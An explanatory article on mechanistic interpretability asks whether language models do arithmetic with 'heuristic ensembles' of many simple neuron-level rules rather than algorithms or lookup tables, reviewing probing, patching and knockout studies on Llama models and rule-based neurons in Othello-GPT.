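# Heuristic ensembles: a third kind of solution between algorithm and lookup table?

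## Algorithms, lookup tables, and how to look inside a transformer

A heuristic ensemble solves a task with many simple rules, each of which favours a set of possible answers rather than a single one. The rules' contributions are added together, and the answer with the highest total is chosen. Researchers mostly call this a "bag of heuristics". In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used the term for how language models do short sums, which they saw as neither a general method of calculation nor the recall of memorized answers. Whether this is a third kind of solution is still disputed. Correct answers alone can't resolve the dispute, because all three kinds of solution can produce them.

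Three people could find 36 + 59 in three different ways. A child who knows column addition adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5 to get 9, so the answer is 95. Someone else has a printed table with a row for every first number and a column for every second number, goes to row 36 and column 59, and reads off 95. A third person has only partial clues. Neither number is very large or very small, so the sum should lie between 80 and 110. The last digits are 6 and 9, so the sum ends in 5. And 36 is a multiple of 3 while 59 leaves a remainder of 2, so the sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Many numbers fit each clue, but if every number gets one point for each clue it fits, 95 gets three points and no other number gets more than two.

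Column addition is an algorithm, a procedure that produces the answer by the same organized steps for every input in its domain. The printed table is a lookup table, a store of separate input-answer pairs. Each entry helps with only one input, so the entry for 36 + 59 is no use for 36 + 60. Each of the clues is a heuristic, a simple rule that responds to a pattern in the input and favours a set of answers but doesn't determine the answer on its own. The clue about size is a range rule, and the clues about the last digit and about division by 3 are residue rules (the last digit of a number is its remainder on division by 10). The clues and the scoring make up a heuristic ensemble.

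These ways of adding also fail differently when a part is removed. Removing one table entry loses only that sum. Without the carry step, the algorithm gets every sum with a carry wrong. Without the clue about division by 3, 95 ties with 85 and 105, though an ensemble with more clues could still break the tie.

### Why there seemed to be only two options

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagined a person who cannot add, but who uses a book to find the sums of lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. In Book A, the first number on the list picks out a chapter, the second a section of that chapter, and so on down twenty levels to a printed total. Book B contains four short procedures for looking up the sum of two digits in a ten-by-ten table, dealing with the carry, working through a whole column of digits, and moving one column to the left.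 Book A would need 10^200 entries, and Levesque put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so Book A cannot exist. Book B would fit in a pamphlet, and he argued that a person who memorizes it has learned to add. He also asked whether some trickier book might produce the sums another way, but he worked out only the table and the procedure in full.

The same two options appear in the wider debate about language models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a sceptical view that these models approximate "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's hypothetical system that passes for intelligent by memorizing a massive table of inputs and outputs. They counter this view with grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorize its training examples, then abruptly starts to get unseen ones right, typically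 as its internal complexity falls. Grokking looks like a table being replaced by something more compact, which made it natural to ask which of the two a network has learned. Nikankin and colleagues also began with this question, asking whether language models add like children who have learned the vertical method or have memorized the sums in their training text, and answered "somewhere in the middle".

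Levesque's argument from size does not rule out a lookup table for the sums in these experiments. Only about half a million ordered pairs of whole numbers have a total of 1000 or less, and a model with billions of parameters could in principle store them all. The boundary between algorithm and lookup table is also not quite as clean as the definitions suggest. Levesque remarked that both of his books contain algorithms of a sort, and Book B contains a small lookup table. Observations like these lead some critics to deny that the categories are sharp at all. Whether or not they are sharp, researchers have to look at how the network gets its answer.

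### From tokens to logits

These networks are transformers, the design behind most large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on Llama3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1000. Their running example, "226 − 68 =", is therefore four tokens long, and the answer, 158, is one more. The model receives 226 as one unit rather than three separate digits, so it would have to recover the digits before it could use them.

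The model also has to produce 158 in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, with no written working and no calculator. Nearly all of the evidence about heuristic ensembles in arithmetic comes from this setting. A model that writes out its carries before it answers faces an easier problem at each step, so results from single-pass arithmetic in small and mid-sized models may not hold for it. They also may not hold for the strongest current systems, which can write out their steps in this way.

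Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model learned for that token in training, and each layer in turn reads it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The stream itself does no processing, and layers pass information to each other only through it.

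A layer adds to the stream in two ways. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. In the arithmetic prompts a handful of heads copy information about the two operands and the operator to the last position, where the equals sign stands. The other part of the layer is the feed-forward block or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and its output, leaving out constant terms, is a sum over them:

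$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad a_i = f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)$$

Here **x** is the running state at that position. Neuron *i* compares it with a fixed vector **k***ᵢ* by taking their dot product, **x** · **k***ᵢ*, which is larger when they match better. The function *f* turns that product into the neuron's activation *aᵢ*. A common choice of *f* sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then multiplies a second fixed vector, **v***ᵢ*, by *aᵢ* and adds the result to the running state. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call **k***ᵢ* a key, which detects a pattern in the input, and **v***ᵢ* a value, which determines how the model responds to that pattern. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) instead uses the term "output vector" for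 **v***ᵢ*, because attention has its own, different keys and values.

Llama 3 and many other recent models use a more elaborate activation. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes how each neuron compares the running state with two fixed vectors, passes one of the results through *f*, and multiplies it by the other. The layer's output is still the sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector, but an activation can now be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector.

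After the last layer the model compares the running state at the final position with a stored vector **u***ₜ* for each token *t* in the vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, its score before scores become probabilities. A function called softmax makes the conversion by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that what counts is the difference between logits. Since the running state is a sum, and since the final comparison preserves sums (apart from a rescaling that affects all tokens together), one can work out what a single neuron contributes directly to the logit of a token:

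$$\text{contribution of neuron } i \text{ to token } t = a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_t)$$

This is the points system from the first example in another form. As an invented example, suppose that forty neurons each add 0.1 more to the logit of 158 than to the logit of 148. Each has little effect alone, but together they create a gap of 4, which makes 158 about 55 times as probable as 148. A neuron can also act indirectly, by changing the input to later layers, but the formula leaves this out.

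Geva and colleagues tested the key-value reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They drew 160 neurons at random, collected the 25 passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron, for instance, responded to text that ended in a time range, such as opening hours. The output vectors were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's output vector scored highest was the actual next word of the passage that activated the neuron most in at most 3.5 per cent of cases, which is far above chance. In the lower layers the rate was close to zero. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the token that the layer as a whole scored highest was not the top token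 of any single neuron in it.

That last figure shows that small contributions can add up to an answer that none of them picks out alone, but not that the neurons are independent rules. Every transformer adds up its neurons' contributions, even one that carries out a tidy algorithm, so finding that many neurons contribute to an answer is not by itself evidence for an ensemble. The evidence has to come from what the neurons respond to and how their contributions fit together. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron is also a reason for caution, because a label such as "results between 150 and 180" may cover only part of what a neuron does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes neurons that respond to several unrelated things as common and as a major challenge for the field.

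### Probes, ablation, patching and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that takes trained networks apart in this way, has methods that only observe a network and methods that intervene in it. Probing is an observational method. The researcher records the running state at some layer and position for many prompts and trains a simple classifier to predict a quantity from it. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to predict the answer to each sum, and got high accuracy only at the last position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The answer can therefore be read from the state at that point, but probing doesn't show whether the model uses it. Testing that requires an intervention.

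Ablation is a blunt method that replaces a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many prompts, to see how much worse the model performs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero is not a special value for the network. A drop in accuracy shows that the model relied on the component but not what it relied on it for, since removing a component that helped the model recognize the prompt as arithmetic would also cause a drop.

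Activation patching is more selective. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. They then ran "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of one attention head or MLP with the saved one, and measured how far probability moved from 158 towards 38. Repeating this for each component and position gives a map of where the computation happens. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the map depends on the choice of prompts, because patching finds only the components that process the difference between them. Comparing "226 − 68 =" with "226 − 69 =" would miss components that handle the first operand or the minus sign. Patching activations from the other prompt into a correct run tests whether the replaced part is necessary for the answer, while patching activations from a correct run into the other run tests whether they are sufficient to restore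 it.

Redundancy can make the test of necessity misleading. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, overwriting one of them in a correct run changes nothing, so both look unimportant. The test of sufficiency finds both, because restoring either one brings the right answer back. Later components also sometimes compensate when an earlier one fails; in a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. An ensemble of overlapping rules is redundant almost by definition, so removing one neuron can understate its role in the answer, and experimenters often have to remove neurons in groups.

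A circuit is a subset of the model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Many definitions require the smallest such subset, though Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers typically test only whether the subset is sufficient. The usual measure is faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that survives when one ablates everything outside the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues calculate it as

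$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

where *NL* is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. They take it for the circuit alone, *NL*(*c*), for the whole model, *NL*(*M*), and for a model with every component ablated, *NL*(∅). A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0, and one that does as well as the whole model scores 1. Their circuit for Llama3-8B averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations.

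This is a high score, but it does not mean that the circuit alone gets 96 per cent of sums right. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, *NL* is 0.95 and the answer is still wrong. Faithfulness also concerns where the computation takes place, so a circuit could score 0.96 whether its parts carried out an algorithm, a table or an ensemble. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers can ablate with zeros, averages or activations from other prompts, at every token or only at some, and can remove whole components or only the connections between them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists the choices made in several well-known studies, and no two studies used the same combination.

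## What the arithmetic experiments found

After studying whole layers, Nikankin and colleagues examined single neurons to find out how the circuit does arithmetic. They worked out what the important neurons respond to, sorted them by the rule each seemed to follow, and switched off chosen groups to see which problems the model then got wrong. They posted their paper in October 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

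### The models and their sums

The experiments covered Llama3-8B, the much larger Llama3-70B, and two older models with six to seven billion parameters, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. None of the four had extra training on arithmetic, because the aim was to learn what ordinary language training produces. Every prompt had the form "226 − 68 =", with one of the four basic operations, two numbers between 0 and 300, and no worked examples. Division meant whole-number division, so the right answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11. Nikankin and colleagues dropped prompts with a negative answer or an answer too large for a single token, which in the two older models meant anything above 520.

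The models' accuracy on these prompts varied a great deal:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The older models' division scores look better than they are, because half of the division prompts have the answer 0.

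The team used 100 prompts per operation to locate the circuit and another 100 to test it, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. This excludes few prompts for Llama3-8B, but for Pythia-6.9B, any finding about subtraction describes only the 1 in 25 subtraction prompts that the model gets right.

### From layers to neurons

To find the components that matter for "226 − 68 =", Nikankin and colleagues patched in activations from prompts such as "21 + 17 =", one component at a time. Their score for the effect works out as

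$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where *r* is the right answer, 158, *r′* is the answer to the other prompt, 38, and *P* and *P\** are probabilities before and after the patching. Suppose the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while that of 38 rises from 0.001 to 0.003. The first ratio is then 3 and the second is 2, so half their sum is 2.5 and the score is 1.5. Both changes are relative, so a tiny absolute rise for 38 can count for more than the loss of half the probability of 158. This could have distorted the ranking, but when the team scored changes in logits instead, the same components came out on top.

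In the resulting map, the first-layer MLP acts at the positions of 226, the minus sign and 68, adding information about each number separately. One of its neurons activates for numbers above 100, another for numbers near 17 or 170, and another for numbers that leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 10, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy information to the equals sign, one from each of the three earlier tokens. When the team blocked these tokens from receiving information from the tokens before them, the circuit worked just as well. The head that reads 68 therefore passes on information about 68 alone, and the two numbers seem to be combined only at the equals sign, around the middle of the network. Probes also begin to find the answer at the equals sign from layer 16. From that layer on, the circuit consists almost entirely of MLPs, so Nikankin and colleagues concluded that these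 MLPs write the answer into the running state.

The faithfulness of 0.96 is for a single circuit containing every attention head that any of the operations needs. Separate circuits with six heads each reached 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction and 0.96 for division. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90, so the account fits it less well.

Patching one neuron at a time showed that very few neurons in each later layer have a large effect. For each operation, faithfulness stayed high when the team kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the sixteen later layers (about 1.5 per cent of each layer, or 3,200 neurons in total) and replaced the others with their average activations. Nikankin and colleagues treat roughly 45 per cent of each operation's important neurons as unique to it. That figure seems too high. It appears to come from the average overlap between two operations'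 lists, measured as the share of neurons on at least one list that were on both, which was 54 per cent. If the lists are equally long, about 70 per cent of each list also appears on the other. Addition and subtraction, for example, share most of their important neurons, though the team analysed each operation separately.

### What the neurons respond to

For each important neuron the team drew a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, and coloured each cell by how active the neuron was on that sum. Many of the grids contained shapes that a person can easily describe. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is highly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and so on "226 − 68 =". The team also checked which number tokens each neuron's output vector favours, by comparing the vector directly with the stored vector for each token, a method known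 as the logit lens. From many such grids they drew up five types of heuristic:

| Type | When the neuron is active | An example, with number tokens that its output vector favours |
|---|---|---|
| Range rule | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Additions with results from 240 to 270: 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Residue rule ("modulo") | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder | Subtractions with results divisible by 8: 192, 384, 288, 576 |
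| Digit pattern | An operand or the result fits a three-digit template | Additions with 6 as the tens digit of the result: 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | Subtractions of a number from itself: 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Divisions with the result 1, 2, 7 or 8: 8, 446, 770, 7 |

The types overlap. A template for numbers ending in 8 is also a residue rule, and the team counted such cases as digit patterns. The multi-result type, which they used only for division, is a weaker description than the others. They took the set of results from the answers the neuron promotes most, so the label partly restates the observation. A neuron that promotes 1, 2, 7 and 8 for no visible reason looks more like a few table entries than a rule.

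Nikankin and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both operands, and its output vector raises the logits of fitting answers, as the 150-to-180 neuron does. An indirect heuristic depends on only one operand. One example is a neuron in layer 16 that is active when the first number in an addition is at most 50. The number tokens whose logits its output vector raises most are 922, 169, 322 and 258, which have no obvious connection with small numbers. Neurons like this one often seem to pass information to later layers instead of directly raising the logits of answers. An ensemble with many indirect heuristics therefore has some internal order, since later rules depend on the output of earlier ones.

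On this account, "226 − 68 =" activates an indirect neuron because 226 is even, a direct neuron because the result lies between 150 and 180, and many others for other reasons. The hypothesis is that the model answers 158 because that number gets more of the small boosts from direct neurons than any other number does.

### How a neuron gets its label

Nikankin and colleagues automated the matching because there were thousands of neurons to classify. To test whether a neuron follows the rule "result between 150 and 180", the procedure lists every subtraction that fits the rule, about 4,200 of the roughly 45,000 subtractions with numbers up to 300. It then ranks the subtractions for that neuron, takes the same number from the top, and counts how many appear on both lists. If at least 60 per cent do, the neuron gets the label. The ranking uses the neuron's activation for an indirect rule. For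 a direct rule, it uses the activation multiplied by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer, which reflects how much the neuron contributes to that answer.

No independent record exists of which neuron follows which rule, so the team chose the threshold of 0.6 by estimating by hand how many false matches and misses each setting produced. This threshold is much harder to meet by chance for some rules than for others. About 9 per cent of an unrelated neuron's top sums would fit the rule "result between 150 and 180" by chance, so 60 per cent is strong evidence of a connection. The rule "first number even" fits about half of all sums, so an unrelated neuron would already reach about 50 per cent. A neuron that meets the threshold may still have up to 40 per cent of its top sums outside its rule.

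The procedure labelled 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, and many neurons got several labels. This was partly because there were so many rules. The residue rules alone cover eleven divisors with 83 possible remainders between them, and each can apply to the first number, the second or the result. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, applied the same kind of matching to 320 addition neurons in Llama3-8B but allowed only rules about a single digit of the result. Only 66 of the neurons, about a fifth, got a label. Yet a linear classifier that read the activations of all 320 neurons together could identify each digit of the result with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

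Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of rules is a limitation. They looked for patterns that people recognize, and the model may divide up the sums in some other way. The 9 per cent of neurons without a label were also selected for their effect on the answer, but the team found no clear pattern in them. They suggested that these neurons might prove to belong to the ensemble too if someone could work out what they respond to.

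### Switching off the rules

Labels based on activation describe only when a neuron is active. To test whether the rules affect the answers, the team ran two knockout experiments, setting selected neurons' activations to zero.

In the first experiment, the researchers removed one rule at a time. For the rule "first number even", they switched off every neuron with that label and tested the model on 100 sums with an even first number and 100 with an odd one, all of which it had previously answered correctly. If the labelled neurons did some general job, such as recognizing that the prompt is arithmetic, accuracy should have fallen equally on both groups. For most rules, it fell further on the sums that fit the rule. Accuracy on those sums fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent to 66.

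So the model still answered about two-thirds of the sums correctly after a rule that applied to them was removed. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons are inactive on sums that their rule should cover, so removing them doesn't change those answers. The model also uses several unrelated rules for each sum, so the remaining ones can still produce the right answer. We would expect the second reason to hold for an ensemble, but the experiment cannot separate it from the first.

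The second experiment started from a single sum. For "226 − 68 =", the team listed the rules that apply to 226, to 68 and to the correct result, and switched off the neurons that best matched these rules. As a control, they switched off an equal number of neurons chosen at random from rules that do not apply to the sum. Accuracy fell much further than in the control in all four models, most clearly in the two Llama models. The labels therefore predict which neurons a particular sum depends on, which is the best evidence in the paper that they describe how the model works. The team also assumes that the rules are independent of each other, which is less clear. An algorithm that spread its work over many neurons, each active on only part of the range, could break down just as selectively.

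Du and colleagues showed that addition in Llama3-8B depends on few neurons. Switching off their 320 neurons cut accuracy from 92.0 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while switching off 320 random ones left it at 92.1 per cent. They then tried to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder than causing just any error. Given "120 + 16 =", they switched off the 50 neurons most important for results ending in 6 and set the 50 most important for results ending in 7 to their average level on sums with those results. The answer changed from 136 to 137.

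Over all pairs of last digits, this steering worked 81 per cent of the time. It worked 68 per cent of the time for the tens digit, but only 39 per cent for the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons. Success also depended on the pair of digits. Turning a final 8 into a 7 nearly always worked, while turning a final 9 into a 4 worked only 22 per cent of the time. The distance between digits should make no difference if each digit had its own separate rule. Du and colleagues suspected a link with research that describes the model as representing numbers as points on a helix, but they did not test it.

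### Sums the model gets wrong

Llama3-8B gets 3 per cent of these additions and 16 per cent of the multiplications wrong. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations. Too few rules may apply to some problems. Alternatively, enough rules may apply, but some neurons stay inactive when their rule fits, or the neurons' output vectors give the right token too little support.

They compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more associated heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. They then added up all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the logit of the correct answer. The total was slightly lower for the wrong sums, and they concluded that this weaker contribution was the main reason for the errors.

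The evidence for this is weak. The difference was slight, the sample was small, and the measurement covers only the support for the correct answer. The model can still answer 148 when 158 has its usual support, if 148 has more than usual. A test of the ensemble account would also need to add up the contributions to the model's wrong answer and show that the rules favoured it. The finding that more rules applied to the failed sums also fits poorly with a simple picture in which each rule that applies adds a vote.

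The paper also suggests that better arithmetic may need fundamental changes to training or architecture, and that adjusting activations afterwards may not be enough. Du and colleagues did correct 213 of 388 wrong last digits by steering, but they had to know the correct digit in advance, so the model could not correct itself this way.

### How the heuristics develop in training

A network might begin with one method and replace it later, as seems to happen in grokking. To look for such a change, Nikankin and colleagues examined published copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during its training. They started with the copy from step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic performance, and examined one every 10,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000.

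The final heuristics developed gradually. At each stage of training, the team counted how many of the final model's heuristic neurons already had the same label, and the share rose steadily from an early point. The earlier copies of the model also contained heuristic neurons that the final model no longer uses, but the neurons shared with the final model accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution at each stage.

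The team then repeated the knockout at each training stage, again choosing which rules to remove for each sum, with 50 correctly answered prompts per operation. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, while removing the same number of random heuristic neurons lowered it much less. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate, algorithm-based mechanism is unlikely at any point in this training.

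The results show that, at least from step 23,000 onwards, the model had no working alternative that could take over when these neurons failed. They don't show how the model first reached good performance, which could have involved a different method. Even at the end of training, the model gets only 4 per cent of subtractions and 30 per cent of additions right, so it may never have reached the stage at which a more general method would replace its heuristics. Comparable checkpoints from a model as accurate as Llama3-8B would be a better test.

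### The same sums in words and code

If the rules respond to numbers and not to the form of a prompt, the model should use the same neurons when a calculation appears in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), using three Llama models with about one, three and eight billion parameters. They presented each calculation in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code, always so that the next token would be the answer. The form made a large difference to accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 75 per cent of the multiplications right in symbols, 97 per cent in code and 65 per cent in words.

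The team selected neurons for each form separately, using 100 correctly answered prompts per operation. Patching every neuron exactly is slow, so they first used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect, then patched only the 2,000 neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effects. They also trained probes to read the answer from the running state. In Llama-3-8B, the probes first passed 50 per cent accuracy at layer 19 for every form of the sum.

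The three lists of important neurons overlapped most when they contained only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The overlap shrank with longer lists, so the lower-ranked neurons seem to be more specific to one form. The team ran two tests on the neurons common to all three lists. The keep-only test replaced all other neurons in the later layers with their averages. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons came close to the whole model's faithfulness with lists of 100 to 500 neurons per layer, while multiplication and division improved more slowly as the lists grew. The knockout test replaced only the shared neurons, and faithfulness fell quickly. Equal numbers of random neurons preserved far less of the performance in the first test, and replacing them in the second reduced it only slightly.

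Naganna and colleagues describe the shared neurons as both necessary and sufficient for arithmetic in the later MLPs. The limit to later MLPs matters because they left the attention heads and earlier layers untouched in both tests, so the shared neurons still received the output of those parts. The results could look the same if those parts had already done most of the calculation.

The next experiment used arithmetic problems that the model got right in one form and wrong in another. For example, it might multiply two numbers correctly in code but not in symbols. The team ran the code version, saved the activations of the shared neurons at the final token, and copied them into the run on the symbolic version. In Llama-3-8B, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions. The method also corrected 80 to 85 per cent of the failed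 multiplications, and about 90 per cent of the failed divisions when the activations came from word problems. With activations from code, the division results were less stable and got worse with longer lists of neurons, perhaps because longer lists include neurons that behave differently in code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

From this, Naganna and colleagues infer that failures in one form come mostly from the wrong activations in a shared circuit rather than from a different circuit. The result fits that reading, but the copied activations come from a run that got the sum right, so they may already contain the answer. The original failure could then have an earlier cause, such as attention heads that passed on the wrong information from the symbols. The study's design includes a mismatched control, which uses activations from a correct run on different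 numbers. Activations from a run on 21 + 17 should push the model towards 38 if they carry a particular answer, but should help with the original sum if they only put the model into a better state for arithmetic. The discussion of the results compares only the matched and random conditions, so it does not settle which happened.

Finally, the team applied the matching procedure with the 0.6 threshold to the shared neurons, separately for each form. In Llama-3-8B, an average of 31 per cent of the neurons had exactly the same set of rule types in all three forms. For addition the figure was 54 per cent, against about 5 per cent when the team shuffled the labels at random. A more lenient measure, the number of rule types two forms had in common as a share of all those found in either, averaged 0.75. Chance explains more of that agreement: for multiplication the score was 0.76, but shuffled labels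 gave 0.57 because many neurons had several types at once. The neurons seem to play similar but not identical roles in symbols, words and code. Some of the disagreement may come from the threshold, since a small change in a neuron's ranking can move it from just above 0.6 to just below.

Some outside evidence supports the idea of shared mechanisms. The company Goodfire found neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B with very similar, periodic activation patterns across four tasks.

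In the 2026 study, nearly four-fifths of the labels for Llama-3-8B's shared neurons on addition in symbols described rules about the result, and most of the rest described rules about a single operand. Because so many of the rules concern the result, it is unclear whether these neurons compute the answer or read out one that the model has already represented.

All the Llama models in these experiments receive a number such as 226 as one token. Naganna and colleagues chose theirs because this lets researchers study the whole answer at a single position. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the written methods people learn depend on separating a number into digits. A model that receives 2, 2 and 6 as three tokens already has the digits separated, and might solve the same subtraction differently.

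## Collections of local rules in board-game and physics models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so it is hard to say what their ideal solution would look like. Networks trained only on a board game or simulated physics are easier to judge, because researchers know the rules that produced the training data. Some of these networks also seem to rely on many local rules, while at least one, a chess network, shows signs of something more organized.

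### How Othello-GPT keeps track of the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can change owner many times during a game.

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves from the list of moves so far. It has eight layers and 25.3 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). The model receives only the position of each move, never the board itself. Linear probes on the running state in the later layers can nevertheless detect whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or belongs to the opponent ("theirs"). When researchers edit the running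 state so that the probes detect a different board, the model predicts moves that would be legal on that board. The model therefore represents the board and uses that representation, but these results don't explain how it works out who owns each square.

In a July 2024 interim report, a team of interpretability researchers gave their best guess that the model combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Their most detailed example is L1N421, neuron 421 in the second layer (layers are numbered from zero). It is active when the last move was A4, on the left edge, and B4 and C4 both hold discs. Its output vector then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

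Suppose White has just played A4, with black discs on B4 and C4 and a white one on D4. The move turns the two black discs white. It is now Black's turn, so all three squares are "theirs" and the rule is right. But the neuron doesn't check the colours, so if White's move had instead captured discs along a diagonal and left a black disc on B4, L1N421 would still push B4 towards "theirs". The team found that in such cases the model identified the correct owner only in later layers.

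They also traced how the neuron gets its information about B4. Neuron 377 in the first layer suppresses L1N421 when B4 is empty. If B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, three attention heads suppress neuron 377, and L1N421 can activate. The same kind of capture can happen one row up, from A5 through B5 and C5, but L1N421 does not respond to it. Over the first five layers, the probes' estimate of who owned a square often rose and fell, as we would expect if many fallible rules contributed to it.

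For the second half of the task, choosing legal moves, the team looked for neurons that detect the lines of discs that make a particular move legal. They scored each neuron with F1, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. A perfect score is 1. On 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, and those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of all the possible patterns. This standard is much stricter than the one for labelling arithmetic neurons.

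*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats the result as causally verified, but the effects were small. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 per cent and changed the probability of other squares by 0.03 per cent. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 per cent. The team suspected that the neurons in this layer even out the probabilities, because every legal move is equally likely in random games.

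The team did not rule out that the model had learned a single succinct algorithm alongside the rules. Their evidence doesn't exclude one either, because they explained only one ownership rule in full, and a quarter of the move patterns had no near-perfect detector in the layers where most detectors were. They also noted that Othello-GPT seems very large for its task, which gives it room to store many rules. A smaller network might have to find a more compact method.

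### Could this network do any better?

Some readers of the report doubted that a better method was available to the model. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move, which takes up to 60 sequential updates. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it has worked out most of the board by around layer 5. Its early layers can't start from the finished board of the previous move, because they can use only what equally early layers produced at previous moves. By the layer where the finished earlier boards become available, the current board should be finished too. The model therefore has to use partial results that are probably right but not certain. One reader who had tried to design the best method for this architecture thought that local rules which promote and suppress information, with attention to gather it across moves, were a very reasonable approach. This was an informal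 judgement, and nobody in the discussion proved that a more compact solution was impossible.

Another reader objected more generally that an algorithm can look like a collection of local checks. A program that checks for legal moves might loop over squares and directions, but if the hardware carries out all the checks at once, an observer sees many local checks and no loop. The reader borrowed a test from circuit theory, under which a list of checks may be an algorithm in parallel form if a short description can generate the whole list. By this test, the fact that L1N421 ignores row 5 matters only if row 5 has no corresponding neuron of its own, or has one that follows a different rule. The July report explained too few ownership rules to settle this. Its pattern neurons look more like a systematic list, because they cover most of the patterns.

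### Why local rules can be exactly right

"Heuristic" often suggests an approximation, but on a finite domain a complete set of local rules can be exact. Consider a move to an empty corner square in Othello. The captured line can run in three directions and contain from one to six discs, which makes 18 patterns. The move is legal if at least one of them is present, and illegal otherwise. In general, for an empty square *s* with a set of patterns *Pₛ*,

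$$\text{legal}(s) = \bigvee_{p \in P_s} \text{present}(p)$$

where the large symbol means "or". The July team counted 1,036 patterns over the whole board. Without the four centre squares, which hold discs from the start, there are 960. A network with a perfect detector for each of these would never be wrong about a legal move, as long as it had the right board to work from. It would not need a rule for lines of any length. On a board without edges, by contrast, the list of patterns would never end.

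Each of these patterns is enough by itself to establish that a move is legal, whereas a heuristic only favours some answers. But several heuristics can together give an exact answer. Suppose a sum is a whole number from 0 to 1000, and a network correctly finds its remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13. Each remainder fits many numbers in that range. For instance, 143 of them leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. But no two numbers in the range share all three remainders, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1001. If each possible answer gets one point for each matching remainder, as in the 36 + 59 example, only the right answer gets three points. Even perfect accuracy within a fixed range is therefore compatible with a heuristic ensemble.

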